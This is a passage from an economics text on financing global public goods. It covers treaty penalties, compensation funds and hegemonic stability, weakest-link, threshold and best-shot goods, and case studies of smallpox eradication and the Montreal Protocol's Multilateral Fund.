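In Example C, a penalty on outsiders of (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 keeps k members together. To keep all ten states together, the penalty has to be 31.5, which is large compared with the 40.5 that each gains from full cooperation. Trade restrictions are one way to impose such a penalty, and they become harsher as membership grows because an outsider has fewer states left to trade with.

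Suppose treaty members stop trading with outsiders, and trade between any two states is worth 4 to each. Leaving the full group then means losing 36 in trade, which lowers the payoff from leaving from 81.5 to 45.5, so every state stays. But when the treaty has few members, outsiders do better by staying out, because a state that joins has to stop trading with everyone still outside. With six members, a seventh state is indifferent. With seven or more, every remaining outsider gains by joining.

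A minimum-participation clause helps states get past this tipping point. If the treaty takes effect only when eight states have signed, the first seven lose no trade by signing early. Without trade restrictions, such a clause is weaker, because if one state refuses to join, the others can drop the clause and go ahead with the treaty.

Governments may be unwilling to impose penalties. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible or legitimate. He recommends splitting climate policy into separate, linked treaties for individual gases.

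Members can also pay outsiders to join. If the three members in Example C bring in a fourth, each gains 2.5, and the newcomer needs only 1.5 to be as well off as it was outside. But each of the original three would then do better by leaving and letting the others pay, so the payments work only if the three have bound themselves to stay. Carraro and Siniscalco reach the same conclusion and find that payments combined with commitment can bring in every country.

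Kornek and Edenhofer (2020), in *The strategic dimension of financing global public goods*, designed a compensation fund that needs no such commitment. Members whose costs are above the average receive money from those whose costs are below it. With all ten states of Example C in the fund, it covers the whole difference between a member's costs and the average. A member that spends another dollar on the good gets 90 cents back, since its dollar raises the average by 10 cents. It bears a tenth of the cost and so chooses to give 10, the optimal amount. All members then have the same costs, so the fund makes no payments.

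The fund covers a smaller part of the difference when it has fewer members. If one state leaves, the other nine get back only 80 cents of each extra dollar and cut their gifts from 10 to 5. The total falls to 46, and the state that left gets 45.5, less than the 50 it had as a member. No member has to act against its own interest to punish the leaver, because a gift of 5 is its best choice under the smaller refund. However, the nine could raise their payoffs from 33.5 to 41.5 by voting to restore the full refund, so the fund holds only if the refund rule is hard to change.

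The result also depends on the payoffs. Kornek and Edenhofer's simulations still come close to the optimum when costs rise more steeply, but the fund achieves little if the value of another unit of the good falls quickly as supply grows. Most international funds instead divide a fixed sum among members in proportion to their efforts. When a member leaves such a fund, the others share the same money among fewer states and contribute more, which rewards the state that left. Kornek and Edenhofer cite the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries, as an example.

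### A single leading state

Some scholars of international relations thought that cooperation needed one dominant state, or hegemon, an idea that became known as hegemonic stability theory. In 1973 the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that for the world economy to be stable "there has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer". He treated stability as a public good that only a state with enough interest and capacity would supply. Supporters of the theory pointed to Britain in the decades before 1900 and the United States after the Second World War, when trade was unusually open.

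A variant of Example C supports part of the argument. Let a state of size s receive the benefit sQ and pay q²/(2s) to contribute q. If one state has size 5 and nine small ones share the other 5 equally, the large state gives 25 when each decides alone, and the small ones together give 2.8. The total is 27.8 instead of 10, though the optimum is still 100. The large state supplies 90% of the good with half of the group's capacity, an extreme case of the exploitation hypothesis.

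Stone and colleagues recount that critics, including the political scientist Duncan Snidal, showed that cooperation does not require a hegemon. A few medium-sized states may take its place. If the large state in the example is split into three equal ones, the total falls to 11.1 when each acts alone. If the three sign an agreement, together they supply 25, as much as the leader did, and none of them gains by leaving.

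Stone and colleagues consider hegemonic stability theory largely discredited because it has little empirical support. In their own model, a leading state decides how much to demand from its partners. In simulations, a very large leader gathers a small group that contributes heavily, and it builds institutions. A smaller leader settles for a broad group that contributes little, so participation generally rises as the leader declines. The model explains cooperation by the leader's size, but the American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 came from a change of policy while the United States was still the world's largest economy.

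### When the total is not what counts

In all the examples so far, the supply of the good is the sum of the contributions, so one state's dollar can replace another's. For other goods, contributions combine differently. In *Global Public Goods*, Buchholz and Sandler (2021) count the way contributions combine as one of four properties that determine how well states will supply a good, along with non-rivalry, non-excludability and how far the benefits reach.

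The supply of a **weakest-link good** depends on the smallest contribution. Matsui and Morduch (2003), in *The Strategy of Global Public Goods*, give the example of containing diseases such as SARS, since an infection that one country fails to stop can reach all the others. Suppose each state's benefit in Example C equals the smallest of the ten contributions. If all give 1, a state that gives less lowers its own benefit, and one that gives more wastes the extra money. Everyone giving 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is the joint optimum. But if all give a half, no state gains by giving more alone, so they can get stuck there. The states need to coordinate their contributions, but nobody has to enforce the result.

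The problem is harder when one state is poor. If the good costs one of the ten states ten times as much to supply, that state gives only 0.1 and the other nine match it. The joint optimum is for each state to give 0.53. The poor state would lose 0.91 by giving that much, but the other nine would gain 2.6 between them, so they can compensate it and still come out ahead. Free riding then returns, because each of the nine would like the others to pay. If they decide separately how much to subsidise, the supply rises only to 0.18.

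**Threshold goods** provide nothing until contributions reach a certain level. Suppose a dam costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of ten states. If each has promised 3, a state that withdraws saves 3 and loses 10, so all keep their promises. But if no state has promised anything, none will pay 30 alone, so giving nothing is also a Nash equilibrium. A joint pledging round suits such goods.

**Best-shot goods** depend on the largest single effort, as with a rocket that deflects an asteroid. If the rocket costs 8 and is worth 10 to each state, one state will build it and the others need not, which is also the best outcome for the group. The states may still disagree about who should build it. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, argues that such goods tend to be undersupplied because leaders would rather leave the cost to another capable country. If the rocket costs 30,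 no state will build it alone, and the states face the same problem as with the dam.

Many goods fall between these types. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe "weaker-link" goods, for which effort above the minimum still helps a little, and "better-shot" goods, for which effort below the maximum also helps a little. Their examples include dikes and atmospheric monitoring.

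### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, because a single country where the virus still circulated could reinfect the rest. It also had a threshold, since rich countries could stop vaccinating only after the last case. The WHO's members adopted the goal in 1959 at the urging of the Soviet Union but relied on voluntary contributions, which raised little money. In 1966 the World Health Assembly agreed, by a margin of two votes, to put about $2.4 million a year from the WHO's regular budget into a stronger campaign. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

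According to the WHO's official history, the smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979. The countries that still had the disease paid about $200 million, and international donors paid $98 million. The largest donors included the United States, Sweden and the Soviet Union, which gave mostly vaccine. The world has since saved more than $1 billion a year.

The United States had seen no smallpox outbreak since 1949, but protection against the disease still cost it about $150 million in 1968, mainly for vaccination and its side effects. That one year's cost was more than all donors together gave to the eradication campaign. Saving that amount each year, starting ten years later, was worth about $1.8 billion in 1967 at a 5% discount rate. The United States would therefore have gained by paying the campaign's entire $300 million cost itself, even if it had thought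 the chance of success was only one in six.

A large gain for the payer made eradication possible, but voluntary funds still ran short and came late for several reasons. Many governments doubted that eradication could work because a costly campaign against malaria was failing at the time. Rich countries could save money only once eradication was complete, so a government that paid early took all the risk. More than one rich country stood to gain enough to justify paying, so each had a reason to wait for another. The savings went to patients, doctors and health departments, while the donations came from foreign aid budgets.

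### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. It began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans at the time. The treaty's 198 parties have now phased out 99.5% of these substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, had reason to cut them even if no other country did. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion up to 2165. The benefit to Americans, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and about $3.6 trillion under the Montreal Protocol. These figures depend on how the agency valued lives far in the future, but the benefits of acting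 alone would exceed the cost even if they were 60 times smaller.

Poorer countries stood to gain less from early action, and their growing production could have undone the rich countries' cuts. The treaty used payments and a trade penalty to encourage them to join. It bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and export markets. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early signatories did not risk being bound nearly alone.

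The payment comes from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed in London in 1990 to set up. China and India joined the treaty only after that meeting. The Fund covers the extra cost to developing countries of meeting their obligations, much like the side payment in Example B. According to the Fund's figures, its adopted budgets from 1991 to 2026 total $6.2 billion, less than twice the UN's regular budget for 2026.

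Only industrialised countries contribute to the Fund. Their shares are an adjusted version of the UN scale of dues, according to a 2026 note from the Ozone Secretariat to the parties. China owes a fifth of the UN's regular budget but pays nothing into the Fund because the treaty classes it as a developing country. Donors may pay in their own currency at a fixed exchange rate, which is meant to encourage prompt payment.

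Payment was incomplete at first. Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII* lists 22% of contributions for 1991–96 as outstanding. More than half of the missing $151 million was for 1996, and the Fund expected most of that money soon. About 12% of contributions remain outstanding if we exclude everything it expected to receive. The collapse of the Soviet bloc caused some of the early defaults. Ozone Secretariat (1992) attributes 53% of the 1992 shortfall to six former Soviet and eastern European states.

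The treaty now also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the replacements for the older chemicals, which don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to cut HFCs, and by July 2026 it had 173 ratifications, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*. Its ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined doesn't start until 2033, so these countries ratified before the penalty applied.

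Enforcement against members is rare. The parties first suspended a member's trade rights in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older group of chemicals that the treaty will phase out by 2030. Monitoring also has gaps. Scientists measure more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries report emitting. In November 2026 the parties responded by requesting more analysis and asking states to share data voluntarily.

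### The latest round of the Multilateral Fund

The parties also settled the Fund's budget for 2027–29 at that meeting, in Kigali. The treaty's expert panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, which is 41% to 57% of the estimated need. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier rounds. The previous budget, for 2024–26, was $965 million, the largest ever.

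Donors had an argument for what looks like cheap riding. At the talks in July, Australia and the United States said that the last round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates led to large unspent balances. The $335 million left over supports their argument, as does the slow pace of work on HFCs. By October, the Fund had approved first-stage plans worth only $174.5 million in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The panel also conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 developing countries still outside the amendment would join.

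China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye wanted the budget to match the panel's estimate. They don't pay for the Fund, so they have little reason to question a high figure, just as donors have little reason to question a low one. Small island states argued that although they use few refrigerants, each still needs training, customs controls and licensing, which cost almost as much in a small country as in a large one. The leftover money is a total for all countries, so it can't be used to judge whether small island states have enough.

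### What carries over to agency budgets

Most agency budgets lack the features that made these two agreements work. The United States expected to gain more from eradicating smallpox, and from cutting its own CFCs, than the whole effort would cost it. A government that gives another million dollars to the WHO's core budget can expect only a small part of the benefit. Donors could also stop paying once smallpox was eradicated, but disease surveillance needs money every year, and a government can always plan to pay next year instead.

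Members of the ozone treaty could also withhold trade that outsiders wanted. The WHO can't sensibly withhold an outbreak warning from a state that hasn't paid, because the disease would spread to states that have. Agencies can withhold votes and senior posts, but these are worth far less to a large state than trade.

The lesson about weakest links applies more directly to epidemics, because weak laboratories and clinics in the countries least able to pay for them make everyone else less safe. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to fund them. The Pandemic Fund pays for such laboratories and clinics, but it has raised far less than its founders wanted, as the subsidy example predicts when each donor decides alone.

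Even in the ozone treaty, the trade measures enforce cuts in chemicals, not payments into the Fund. The money has come from a small group of rich countries that accept a formula. New contributions now total $120 million a year, slightly less than the United States alone used to owe the WHO in annual dues.
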